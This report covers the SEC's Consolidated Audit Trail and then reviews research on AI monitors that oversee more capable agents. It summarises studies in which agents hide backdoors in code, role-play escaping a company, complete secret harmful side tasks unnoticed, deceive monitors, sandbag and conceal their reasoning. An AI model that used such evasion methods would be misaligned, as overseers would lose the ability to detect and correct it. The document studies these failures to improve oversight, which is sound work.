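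The system became cheaper per record than the SEC's 2016 figures implied. Those figures work out at about $3.80 per million records, while dividing the first 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives about $1.60. The comparison is rough, because the budget includes fixed costs and the two counts may define a record differently. But it suggests that the planners' main mistake about running costs was to underestimate how much the market would grow. Higher volume does less to explain the cost of building the system, which was about eight times the top of the expected range.

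Brokers put more of the blame on governance. Each exchange and FINRA has a vote on the committee that runs the CAT, but brokers have none. They sit on an advisory committee whose recommendations the operating committee can ignore. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, told the SEC that the operating committee had ignored them. Its complaint is partly about who pays, but the weakness is real, because the companies approving the budget could hope to send most of the bill to someone else.

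### Who should pay?

In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA and two thirds to brokers. The exchanges and FINRA could recover their third by filing new fees on brokers, which took effect immediately upon filing. The American Securities Association, a trade body for financial firms, challenged the formula in court.

On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the SEC's order. Sidley's summary gives two grounds. First, brokers could end up paying the entire cost, which conflicted with the original intention to share it so that the exchanges had a reason to keep it down. Second, the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though the real costs had turned out to be several times higher. The court delayed the effect of its ruling by 60 days and left the database running. It declined to decide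 whether the CAT itself was lawful.

The exchanges and FINRA then used reserves collected under the rejected formula to keep the system going. Citadel asked the SEC for new limits on those reserves, and the SEC said it would consider them in a wider review. The company that the exchanges and FINRA jointly own had proposed much the same formula again in September 2025. FINRA objected through its lawyer (Johnson, 2025), but the SEC approved a version of the formula in March 2026.

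The new formula again splits fees equally among the exchange (or FINRA), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as described in *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Fees depend on the number of shares traded. Each listed share counts as one, and a typical option counts as 100 because it covers 100 shares. A trade in 100 unlisted shares counts as only one share, because many of them cost less than a dollar and trade in enormous numbers.

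Unlike in 2023, the exchanges and FINRA cannot file a fee that passes their CAT bill directly to brokers, and nobody can bill brokers for the CAT after 31 March 2028. But the SEC says the exchanges and FINRA may still recover regulatory costs indirectly through their other fees, if it finds the increases reasonable. These changes only partly address the court's first objection, because an exchange that raises its general fees a little each year has less reason to worry about the CAT's budget than one that has to pay from its profits.

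Eight days after the SEC approved the formula, the American Securities Association went back to the same court to challenge it. Citadel Securities is also a petitioner in the new case, No. 26-10936. Berry and Coleman, writing in support of the challengers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, point out that the SEC described the formula as almost identical to the old one in most important respects. FINRA (2026) also filed a proposal to charge brokers for some costs from before 2022 that it had not yet invoiced.

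### The data regulators gave up

The SEC began cutting costs before it lost in court. In December 2024 it relaxed the rules for processing, searching and storing quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options. In September 2025 it allowed more time for linking orders and loosened the requirements for handling late reports. Further changes in early 2026 let the exchanges and FINRA delete more data.

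| Data | What changed | Likely effect on an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, addresses and birth years | The CAT no longer collects them | An analyst has to ask a broker who a customer is |
| All data older than three years | The owners may delete it | The early part of a long scheme may be missing |
| Options market makers' quotes | The owners may delete them after six months | There is much less time to find a pattern of misleading quotes |
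| Intermediate versions of each day's records | The owners may delete them after 15 days | Probably small, since the corrected version remains |

The 2024 and 2025 changes, along with other savings, cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million. That is $92 million less than the first 2025 budget but still nearly three times the 2016 estimate. The exchanges and FINRA expect further savings from the early 2026 changes, which include the deletions in the table.

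The three-year limit looks short, given that Sarao spoofed for about five years and JPMorgan's traders for about eight. Those cases involved markets outside the CAT, but people can manipulate shares for just as long. If investigators suspect someone, they can presumably save the relevant data before it is deleted, so the deletions will do more to protect people nobody suspects yet. Older SEC rules require brokers to keep many of their own records, so some evidence would survive elsewhere, but investigators would have to collect it firm by firm, as they did in 2010.

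Deleting options quotes is easier to defend on cost because there are so many of them, and market makers cancel quotes all day for legitimate reasons. But investigators can't identify a misleading quote from completed trades alone, and six months is a short time to notice a pattern, work out what it means and open a case.

The exchanges and FINRA have also asked for comments on abolishing customer IDs, though they haven't formally proposed it. Losing the IDs would probably do more damage than the other cuts, because analysts could no longer tell whether one customer was behind a burst of cancellations at several brokers, the same gap MIDAS had. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that its exchanges need the IDs to do their regulatory work effectively.

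### Privacy and the missing mandate

Berry and Coleman argue that the SEC never had the authority to create the CAT. The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency a decision of great economic and political importance, and no law mentions this database. They also argue that searching it amounts to searching the private records of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. The SEC says two sections of the Securities Exchange Act, on record-keeping and the national market system, give it enough authority.

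Other critics worry about theft. Chris Iacovella, who runs the American Securities Association, called the database a "honeypot" of investors' information (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Randall also reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove ordinary investors' details from the database.

On the other side, FINRA (2026) describes the CAT as essential to overseeing markets and says it could not produce such a record on its own. The SEC says the CAT is the only source that lets regulators follow individual orders across markets. Regulators use its records of cancelled and modified orders to investigate spoofing and similar manipulation. These are convincing reasons for investigators to want the data, but they don't show how much more misconduct investigators catch with it. A count of cases that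 regulators could not have brought without the CAT would make the defence much stronger.

The disagreement is sharpest over searches without a suspect. In 2019 the chair of the CAT's operating committee told Congress that regulators can't easily give a reason for each search in advance, because they may see something abnormal without knowing what they are looking for. Berry and Coleman quote this as evidence of how intrusive the system is. It also fairly describes how anyone finds a new kind of misconduct. CFTC staff missed Sarao's spoofing in 2010 while they were looking for something else, and a rule limiting searches to known suspects would have made that mistake more likely.

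Keeping customer IDs but removing names seems a reasonable compromise. Analysts can still search everyone's trading for patterns, but they have to ask a broker separately to identify someone. This takes them longer, but leaves much less for a thief to steal. The compromise won't satisfy people who object to the government collecting the records at all, and it doesn't address the argument that Congress never approved the system.

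### Where matters stood in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. It would repeal Rule 613, run the database itself or through a contractor, and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, but directly to the SEC or whoever it appoints. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not given a date for a final rule.

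Many of the organisations that fought over the bill like this idea. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a large trade body, had all supported public funding earlier in the year. The American Securities Association also welcomed the November proposal. Paying nothing directly appeals to them, of course, but they also have a serious argument that an agency will be more careful about the cost if it has to justify it to Congress.

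Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control of the CAT, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). This seems wise, because the current arrangement, though unpopular, does pay for the system, and a database that receives hundreds of billions of reports a day can't easily stop for a budget dispute. Funding from Congress would also weaken the argument that Congress never agreed to the CAT, although a budget line is not the same as a law authorising the database.

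### Adding a record to a market that already exists

Some of the CAT's expense comes from fitting it around systems that firms had already built. FINRA CAT accepts data in a range of formats and has to convert it all before regulators can use it. SEC staff say this causes further problems in processing and interpreting the data. Many trading systems already exchange messages in a common industry format called FIX. In 2023, two industry groups suggested that taking reports from those messages, instead of from downstream systems, might have made it easier to match both sides of a handover. The SEC is now asking whether to adopt FIX or something like it. Switching in 2026 would mean rewriting reporting software that brokers and exchanges have spent years getting to work.

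Regulators started early with Nasdaq shares in 1996 and options in 2000, but they ended up with separate records that they struggled to join together. An earlier start would not have been enough by itself, because regulators lacked an agreed way to identify an order and its customer as the order moved between firms. A rule requiring one would have been fairly cheap while there were fewer firms and systems to change, and it would have stayed useful even if nobody could yet afford to store everything.

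By the time the SEC imposed a common system, established companies disagreed about its design and cost. The market kept growing while they argued, so the finished database needed about ten times the planned capacity. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows that regulators can add a detailed record to a fast market decades late. It also shows that such a record is vulnerable, because the CAT's owners were cutting back the data they kept within months of completing it.

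## How does detection change as an agent outgrows its monitor?

A complete record only helps a reviewer who can recognise misconduct in it, and CFTC staff had a complete record but missed the spoofing. An AI monitor that sees an agent's full trajectory can also miss misconduct if the agent is better than the monitor at the work under review. Companies can't always avoid this, because the model that most needs monitoring is usually the newest, and they have no stronger model to monitor it with.

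Several groups have measured how the capability gap between agent and monitor affects detection. They instruct one model to do something it shouldn't, have another model look for it, and repeat the test with stronger and weaker models in both roles. Monitors mostly do worse as the agent becomes more capable relative to them, but how much worse depends heavily on the task and on what the monitor can read.

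### Rating agents and monitors like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a two-player game. ("Scalable oversight" is the field's name for having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.) One player, which they call Houdini, tries to get something past the other, which they call the Guard. Each model plays both roles against the other models and receives a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning. If the agent's rating is d points above the monitor's, then:

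chance that the monitor wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

When the monitor and the agent have equal ratings, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching the agent. That chance falls to 36% if the agent leads by 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the monitor by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To predict how a future pair of models would do, Engels and colleagues also need to know how skill at the game depends on general capability. They measure general capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

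The assumed relation between general capability and skill at a game has three parts. Below some level of capability, a model can't play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with capability. Eventually it levels off because there is nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

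On the rising part, each role has a slope and an intercept. The slope is the number of points of game skill that a model gains for each point of general capability. The intercept sets how high the line starts, and comparing the two intercepts shows which side the game favours to begin with. Write m for a slope and b for an intercept, and suppose the monitor has general capability g while the agent is ahead by some gap. The agent's lead at the game is then:

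d = (b of agent − b of monitor) + (m of agent × gap) + (m of agent − m of monitor) × g

The middle term is how much the capability gap reduces detection. It depends on the agent's slope, which is how much general capability adds to the agent's skill at hiding things. If the slope is small, a large gap reduces detection only a little.

The last term is more worrying, because it can grow while the gap in general capability stays the same. Suppose a monitor and an agent are evenly matched at some game, and the agent gains one point of skill per point of general capability while the monitor gains only half a point. If both improve by 400 points in general capability, the gap between them doesn't change, but the agent now leads by 200 points at the game and the monitor's chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 24%. If the two rates were swapped, it would have risen to 76%.

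### Four games and a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four games, using up to 14 models. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player secretly working against them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, one model alters a working program to give a wrong answer on a chosen input, and another inspects the code. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a narrator model decides what happens.

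They then calculated how often the monitor would succeed against an agent 400 general points above it. The rates already assume the best possible use of intermediate models as stepping stones.

| Game | Who gains more from general capability | Monitor's success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The villagers, who act as the monitor | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge, who acts as the monitor (the debaters' ratings stay flat) | 51.7% |
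| Backdoor Code | The model that alters the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor (the escaping AI's rating stays mostly flat) | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the exception only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so the success rates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines past the data. This seems to matter a lot for Backdoor Code, where, among the models tested, even the strongest attackers did not clearly beat the weakest monitors more than half the time.

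Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their altered programs worked. Engels and colleagues found that working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the monitor than those written by weaker ones. If that held for later models, the attacker's slope should flatten once models can reliably write a working backdoor, and the 10% figure would be too pessimistic. It might not hold, since the strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o.

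The low rate for Wargames probably has little to do with the capability gap between agent and monitor. The escaping AI did about equally well whether it was a strong or a weak model, so the monitor would have struggled against an opponent at its own level too.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these games are simple. They prompted models to deceive but did not train any to do it well. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and a person would often have spotted them. Role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and a real pair of debaters might collude against the judge. I think the fitted slopes are more useful than the four percentages, because the slopes differ so much between games.

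### Checking a model with a model that passed a check

A weak monitor can oversee a much stronger model indirectly, through models of intermediate capability. If a company trusts model A and wants to use model C, which is 400 points more capable, it could have A check model B, halfway between them, and then have B check C. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each check covers a smaller capability gap, but every check has to work, because if A passes a bad B, B will then check C. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step.

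Suppose a game favours neither side and both slopes are 1, so that each point of general capability adds a point of skill in either role. If A checks C directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the company puts B in between, A is 200 points behind B, and B is 200 points behind C. Each check then works 24% of the time, and both work only 5.8% of the time, so adding B makes oversight less likely to succeed.

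Now suppose checking is easier than hiding by 400 points. A is then evenly matched with C and succeeds 50% of the time. With B in between, the checker is effectively 200 points ahead at each step, so each check works 76% of the time and both work about 58% of the time.

| Number of checks | Chance that all succeed, no advantage for the monitor | Chance that all succeed, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
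| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% |

So chaining helps only where the task gives the checker more than a slight advantage. With equal slopes and a 400-point gap, two checks beat one only if the advantage is more than about 174 points. At that break-even point, either plan works 21% of the time. In this example, three checks do worse than two even with the 400-point advantage.

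The best number of checks depends on how much monitors and agents each gain from added capability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where monitors gain more than agents do, longer chains of checks become the better choice as the capability gap between agent and monitor grows. In Backdoor Code, two checks are best over a limited range of gaps, and at larger gaps a single check is the least bad option.

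Companies also keep training stronger models, so they would have to repeat the exercise. Engels and colleagues point out that if every repetition carries the same risk of permanent failure, the chance of staying in control shrinks exponentially. With a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of staying in control would be below half after seven repetitions.

This multiplication assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues ran only single checks, and they note that errors could compound or partly cancel when one check depends on another. Compounding seems more likely if the models come from the same company, because they will share a lot of training data and perhaps some blind spots.

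A company faces a version of this choice whenever it replaces an old monitor with a newer model. The newer model narrows the capability gap with the agent, but the company has had less time to learn whether that model is trustworthy.

### METR's experiment with agents and monitors of different strength

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested mismatched agents and monitors on more realistic work in January 2026. It gave agents a main task and told them to also complete a side task without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks were mostly software and research problems, such as looking up an election result or finishing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks would take a person from about ten seconds to two hours. Some were harmless, like counting the odd numbers in a list, and others were harmful, like installing software with a known security hole.

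The monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than its assigned work. Some models give higher probabilities than others for the same behaviour, so METR also ran the agents on the main tasks alone and set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of those runs.

METR compared agents with monitors by their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, has the AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

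GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. GPT-5 itself usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. Its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

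In the monitoring experiment, models with longer time horizons, meaning they can handle longer tasks, were better both as agents and as monitors. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, side tasks tended to go uncaught more often the longer the agent's time horizon was relative to the monitor's. When monitors could see the reasoning, METR had less data and the pattern was less clear.

"Uncaught" here means that the agent completed the side task and the monitor didn't flag the run. If the agent failed the side task, the run didn't count as uncaught, even if the monitor didn't flag it. Part of the correlation could therefore come from stronger agents being better at side tasks, as with the working backdoors in the study by Engels and colleagues.

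In runs where GPT-5 completed its side task, the average catch rate across monitors rose from 52% to 80% when the same monitors could read its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, but monitors also caught Claude more often to begin with. The two agents' results cover different sets of runs, so they aren't directly comparable.

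### How far to trust those results

METR calls this early work, and the numbers are noisy. Even with 120 innocent runs, the 5% threshold depends on only about six of them. In the worst cases, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair was about 50 percentage points wide.

Some transcripts were also too long for some of the weaker monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fit 23% of them in its context window, and METR gave these a suspicion score of zero. DeepSeek R1 had the same problem with 8.7%. Splitting long transcripts into pieces might fix much of this, so the weak monitors' misses shouldn't all be attributed to poor judgement.

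METR had not trained or tuned the agents to avoid detection, and most of them behaved quite suspiciously. Agents that were good at avoiding detection would probably be caught less often. The monitors could also be improved, since METR hadn't put much effort into their prompts.

METR also found no convincing relation between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor, but suspects this is because the experiment had so few tasks. It would be good news for overseers if longer tasks were no harder to monitor, but this experiment can't establish that.

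### Is a time horizon ratio a good measure of the gap?

The same ratio between an agent's time horizon and its monitor's can describe very different gaps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A monitor with a 3-minute horizon is closer in capability to an agent with a 30-minute horizon than the ratio suggests.

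The ratio also changes with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A monitor that is well matched to its agent on code could therefore be badly matched on other work. A time horizon also measures how well a model does tasks, which is only indirectly related to how well it spots another model misbehaving.

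Measuring the newest models is harder still. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) reports that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we treat Opus 4.5's five hours as exact, the ratio between the two could be anything from about 1 to 13. METR says the uncertainty is a bit smaller when comparing models with each other, because they tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

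In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Measurement had not become easier by November, when METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Despite these problems, the trend gives a rough idea of how quickly a monitor falls behind the newest agents. Cotra notes that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a company that used the newest agents but kept the same monitor for a year would see the ratio grow almost fourfold.

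### What happens with newer models?

The closest thing to a follow-up with newer models is *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. It studied monitors that question the agent while it works. For instance, if an agent sends a meeting agenda to someone outside the company, the monitor can ask about the extra recipient. The monitor can't block any action and can ask about one only after it happens.

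In one experiment, five agents worked on ten tasks involving areas such as email, banking and travel, and each agent also had a harmful side objective. The agents completed the harmful objective in 46.0% of runs when they expected questions but received none, and in 20.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 asked them frequent questions.

The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini also helped. Its questions reduced completion by 16.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 27.8) against the three agents that scored above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. It asked more questions than Opus but reduced completion by less, so capability still seems to matter, though the two figures cover different groups of agents.

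This result is encouraging, but it concerns prevention, and a monitor that changes an agent's behaviour hasn't necessarily identified what the agent was doing. The questions had to be about something the agent had actually done, since stock questions left completion at 44.4%. Completion appeared to be higher when the questions seemed to come from an intern instead of an official monitor. Agents may have been partly deferring to authority, which would be a poor safeguard against an agent determined to misbehave.

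Shan and colleagues tested some of this with prompts that permitted agents to deceive the monitor. Questions from Opus still cut completion from 53.8% to 32.5%, but the researchers didn't test any agent trained to evade monitoring. Frequent questions also appeared to interfere with honest work, as success on ordinary tasks was 4 to 9 points lower, depending on the monitor.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents haggling over a used car, has a far larger mismatch between monitor and agent. The seller was instructed not to disclose that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. A monitor with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) read the reasoning of sellers, the largest of which had at least 235 billion, and warned the buyer when it detected concealment.

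Buyers walked away more often with the monitor's help, but the weaker buyers often couldn't turn a warning into a fair counter-offer and sometimes accepted a bad deal anyway. The capability gap was now in whoever had to act on the alert, rather than in the monitor. Coffey and colleagues checked a sample of 60 alerts by hand to see whether they were genuine, but this check can't measure how much concealment the monitor missed. Detection was also easy in one respect, because the monitor could compare the seller's private reasoning with what the seller told the buyer.

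Monitors may not be able to rely on such reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relation between a model's capability and how easy its reasoning is to monitor, though the models were small. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, has been tracking the properties that make agents possible to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor could lose the kind of advantage METR measured with GPT-5, even if its capability kept pace with the agent's.

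A strong monitor can also be hard to use for reasons that have little to do with the capability gap between it and the agent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, as a monitor that scores each step of an agent's work out of 100. Sol gave so many harmless steps the maximum score that even the highest threshold produced more than 1% false positives for two of the agents, and more than 2% for one of those two. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine models fell 30 to 49 points short of the best possible result on a monitoring task, and the size of the shortfall had no detectable link to their capability.

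### Is there a safe maximum gap?

The evidence doesn't support a single cut-off for the capability gap between agent and monitor. The studies measure the gap in Chatbot Arena points, time horizon ratios and the Epoch index, and nobody has shown how to convert a gap on one scale into a gap on another. Even on a single scale, the slopes in the four games imply that the same gap can be harmless in one task and serious in another. When the slopes differ, a fixed gap can also become more dangerous as both models improve. METR found a correlation with no obvious sharp change that could serve as a cut-off.

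A limit could still be useful because companies need some rule for replacing monitors, and "never more than one model generation behind" is easy to follow and easy for an outsider to verify. It would at least stop a company from keeping an old, cheap monitor for years. But people might treat any monitor within the limit as adequate, even if it catches very little of the harm they care about.

I would treat the capability gap between agent and monitor as a reason to retest the monitor, and use its catch rate to decide whether to keep it. This fits *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent inside the company. Another is that the monitors can be trusted, which greater capability doesn't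 guarantee.

Such tests need many staged cases. Suppose a monitor catches 83% of harmful acts by the current agent, and the company wants to know whether this would drop to 73% with the next one. By a standard statistical calculation, it needs about 265 cases with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A few dozen would be enough to reveal a collapse in detection, but could easily miss a decline that lets through over 50% more harmful acts.

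## Why do capable monitors still miss things?

A capable monitor can still miss misconduct because nobody told it what to check, because it never received the evidence, or because it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Replacing a monitor that misses too much with a more capable model often works, since stronger models were generally better monitors in METR's experiment, but it may do little about these three problems.

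### Nobody told the monitor what to check

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University tested monitors on a task that sounds easy. A service holds personal data for many customers. One customer asks an AI assistant for one of their own details, such as their delivery address. The monitor reads the exchange and blocks any reply it classifies as leaking another customer's data.

The difficulty depends on what leaks. If the reply contains someone else's address, a monitor that doesn't know the right address can only guess. If the reply gives the delivery address as "O+", which is a blood type, something has obviously gone wrong. Xu mixed these two kinds of leak in known proportions, which made it possible to calculate the best score any monitor could get:

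best possible score = 50% + 50% × share of leaks that are obvious

The score averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, so guessing earns 50%. When every leak was obvious, a 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value in the reply was on the list of possible values for that field.

Nine AI models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% on the same obvious leaks, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no link between the models' capability and their shortfalls of 30 to 49 points, but with only nine models, the test could have revealed only a strong link. Several of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict almost every time.

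Xu first told the monitors only that they were responsible for privacy and had to decide whether the session was safe to release. Xu then added a rule to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and to block it if it wasn't. Across the seven models tested with and without the rule, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. As expected, the rule made no difference when the leaks were undetectable.

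Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points. Limited capability could account for some of them. The monitors also had to give their verdict in at most 40 tokens (about 30 words), so they had no room to reason first. None of the nine is a leading model today, and a current one with time to reason might work out the rule itself. I take the result as evidence that vague instructions can waste a lot of a monitor's ability, but it is much weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter.

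Specific instructions can also make monitors miss leaks. In another test, Xu gave monitors two runs of the same request, with a different customer's data in the system each time. If the reply changes between runs, the other customer's data may have affected it. Monitors told to compare only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors told to react to any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also blocked 75.7% of harmless replies.

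A company can write a rule for each kind of misconduct it has thought of, but it also needs a way to notice other kinds. The CFTC had no way to notice spoofing in 2010.

A rule that works well for one model and task may fail on another. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties at detecting leaks when it had two runs and a comparison rule, but only 50% on a similar test of whether an assistant was just agreeing with its user.

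### Evidence the monitor never sees

Better instructions can't make up for missing evidence. Xu tested a monitor on leaks that looked like normal replies, varying what the monitor knew and whether it had a comparison rule.

| What the monitor had | Score without a comparison rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two real runs of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
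| The exchange and the correct value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors given only one exchange and the rule had to predict the value in the second run. Their prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had just read. Greater capability would not have helped, because the exchange looked the same whether or not there was a leak.

The chain of thought is often the most useful extra evidence for monitoring AI agents, and it also helped monitors in METR's experiment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a much broader study, published as the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The study used three kinds of tests, 13 in total, to measure how well a monitor can infer something about an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes and does.

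| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the agent's input, for instance by adding a hint that shifts its answer | Evidence that the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with only a few possible routes to the right answer | The route the agent took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task where they can check the behaviour separately, such as a coding task meant to be impossible without cheating | Evidence that the agent cheated |

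OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and leaves 90% of negative cases unflagged scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they had more computing time to think. When the agent was OpenAI's o4-mini, that extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Companies that have to rely on a weaker monitor can therefore partly compensate by letting it think for longer, as long as it can read the agent's reasoning.

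A company can also make the agent itself easier to monitor. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation per task and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Answers might also take longer, but OpenAI didn't count that in the tax. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

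Another option is to question the agent afterwards, for example by asking whether it did "something sketchy". The agent's reasoning about the question helped monitors more than its answer did. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but the method is attractive because a company could use it only on sessions that already look suspicious.

How much an agent's reasoning reveals also depends on its training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* applied the same kind of score to two small models. Training one of them, Qwen3-4B, on maths, code and science brought its score to a peak of 0.54, and adding exercises in following detailed instructions raised the peak to 0.63. Both models' reasoning was harder to monitor on harder tasks, where an overseer most needs help.

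### Doubts about these tests

Only the outcome tests require a monitor to find misbehaviour. The intervention tests mostly show whether an agent mentions what influenced it, and the process tests show whether it writes out its steps. An agent that readily mentions a hint in a physics problem might still not mention that it is sabotaging something. OpenAI found very low scores on a test of whether reasoning about pleasing the user was visible, although scores on most other tests were good. It also acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

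The intervention tests are also limited because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose an agent gives a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least three quarters of those answers, but the agent would have given some of them anyway. Researchers can therefore check whether the monitor flagged enough answers, but they can't confirm that it flagged the ones the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) and an October 2026 research note by OpenAI's Melody Guan and colleagues both derive upper and lower limits on the share of these answers that a monitor caught.

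Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Late in training, the agent had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little left for the monitor to find. The score then mostly reflected noise, which made the agent's reasoning seem harder to monitor.

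To fix this, Guan and colleagues split the 30 runs with each hint and the 30 without it. They use 18 of each to decide whether the hint works and the other 12 to score the monitor, so chance results in the first group can no longer inflate the score from the second. After this correction, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems were usable late in training, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

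Outcome tests are closer to what an overseer needs, but they are hard to build. An agent may find an honest solution to a task that its designers thought impossible. It may also assume an absurd requirement is a typo and openly change it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is cheating. A well-behaved agent also gives the monitor nothing to catch. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran OpenAI's released tests on DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma model, but had no examples for the outcome test because the model never misbehaved on it.

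In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the tests and added results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to the system cards, the safety documents that accompany each model. OpenAI plans to keep reporting results for its leading reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

Regular reporting should help outsiders notice a collapse in scores, but small differences between models will be hard to interpret. A hint that influences one model may not influence the next, so their scores can be based on different problems. The finding that monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning is more reliable, because researchers can test monitors with and without that access on the same runs.

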